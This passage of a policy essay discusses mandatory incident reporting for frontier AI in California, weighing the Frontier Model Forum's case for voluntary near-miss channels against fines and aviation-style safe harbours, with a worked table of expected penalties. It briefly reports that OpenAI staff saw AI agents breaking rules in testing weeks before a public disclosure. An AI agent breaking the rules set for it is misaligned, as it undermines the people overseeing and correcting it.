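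California may soon go further. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors who work inside the companies. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Bauer-Kahan, at another hearing in October, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January. A law passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

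### Candour and negligence

Developers mainly worry that punishment will make people disclose less. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the position of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum accepts mandatory reports for precisely defined incidents. It wants companies to report near misses mostly through voluntary channels, and says the value of sharing there "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then.

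A short first notice in which firms can write "not yet known" deals with the point about deadlines. The case for leaving near misses to voluntary channels has looked weaker since the summer. The six companies had agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this led to concrete safety improvements. But Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the August hearing that her company had searched its test logs because of OpenAI's public disclosure. OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking the rules almost two months before that disclosure. They may not have understood what they saw, in which case they would not have sent a warning through any channel, but a voluntary channel gave them no reason to find out what it meant.

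The Forum is right that a fine can discourage reporting. Suppose a developer breaks its own safety framework, causing an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting the incident would reveal the breach and bring a fine of $1 million. If the company stays silent, it has a 10% chance of paying $2 million for the breach and the missing report, so silence costs it $200,000 on average, $800,000 less than reporting.

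Lawmakers can change this with a safe harbour, a larger fine for hiding incidents, or both. The table leaves out lawsuits and staff time and keeps the 10% chance of discovery.

| Rule | Fine if the company reports | Expected fine if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for the breach, $1 million for hiding it | $1 million | $200,000 |
| The same, with 55% off for reporting | $450,000 | $200,000 |
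| The same, with no fine for those who report | Nothing | $200,000 |
| 55% off for reporting, $5 million for hiding | $450,000 | $600,000 |

The CFTC's largest discount would not by itself make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. A full waiver would, but a careless company would then pay nothing for the breach. The combination in the last row makes reporting cheaper while still penalizing the breach. It works only if California has a better than 7.5% chance of discovering a hidden incident, or about one in 13, and nobody knows whether it does.

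The objection that safe harbours excuse negligence is strongest when the protection is broad. The 12 months of limited liability that the White House task force reportedly proposed would be a poor model if it covered everything a company did in that time. American aviation offers narrower protection. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the aviation regulator can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts, or pilots the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

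An AI law could attach similar conditions to each report. A developer would get the discount if it met the deadline, kept its logs and fixed the fault, but would lose it if it had acted recklessly, lied in the report or let the same fault cause a second incident. Victims would keep their right to sue. SB 53 already makes a small allowance of this kind by exempting statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds from its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Extending that exemption to first notices would let engineers write down what they suspect before the company's lawyers are certain.
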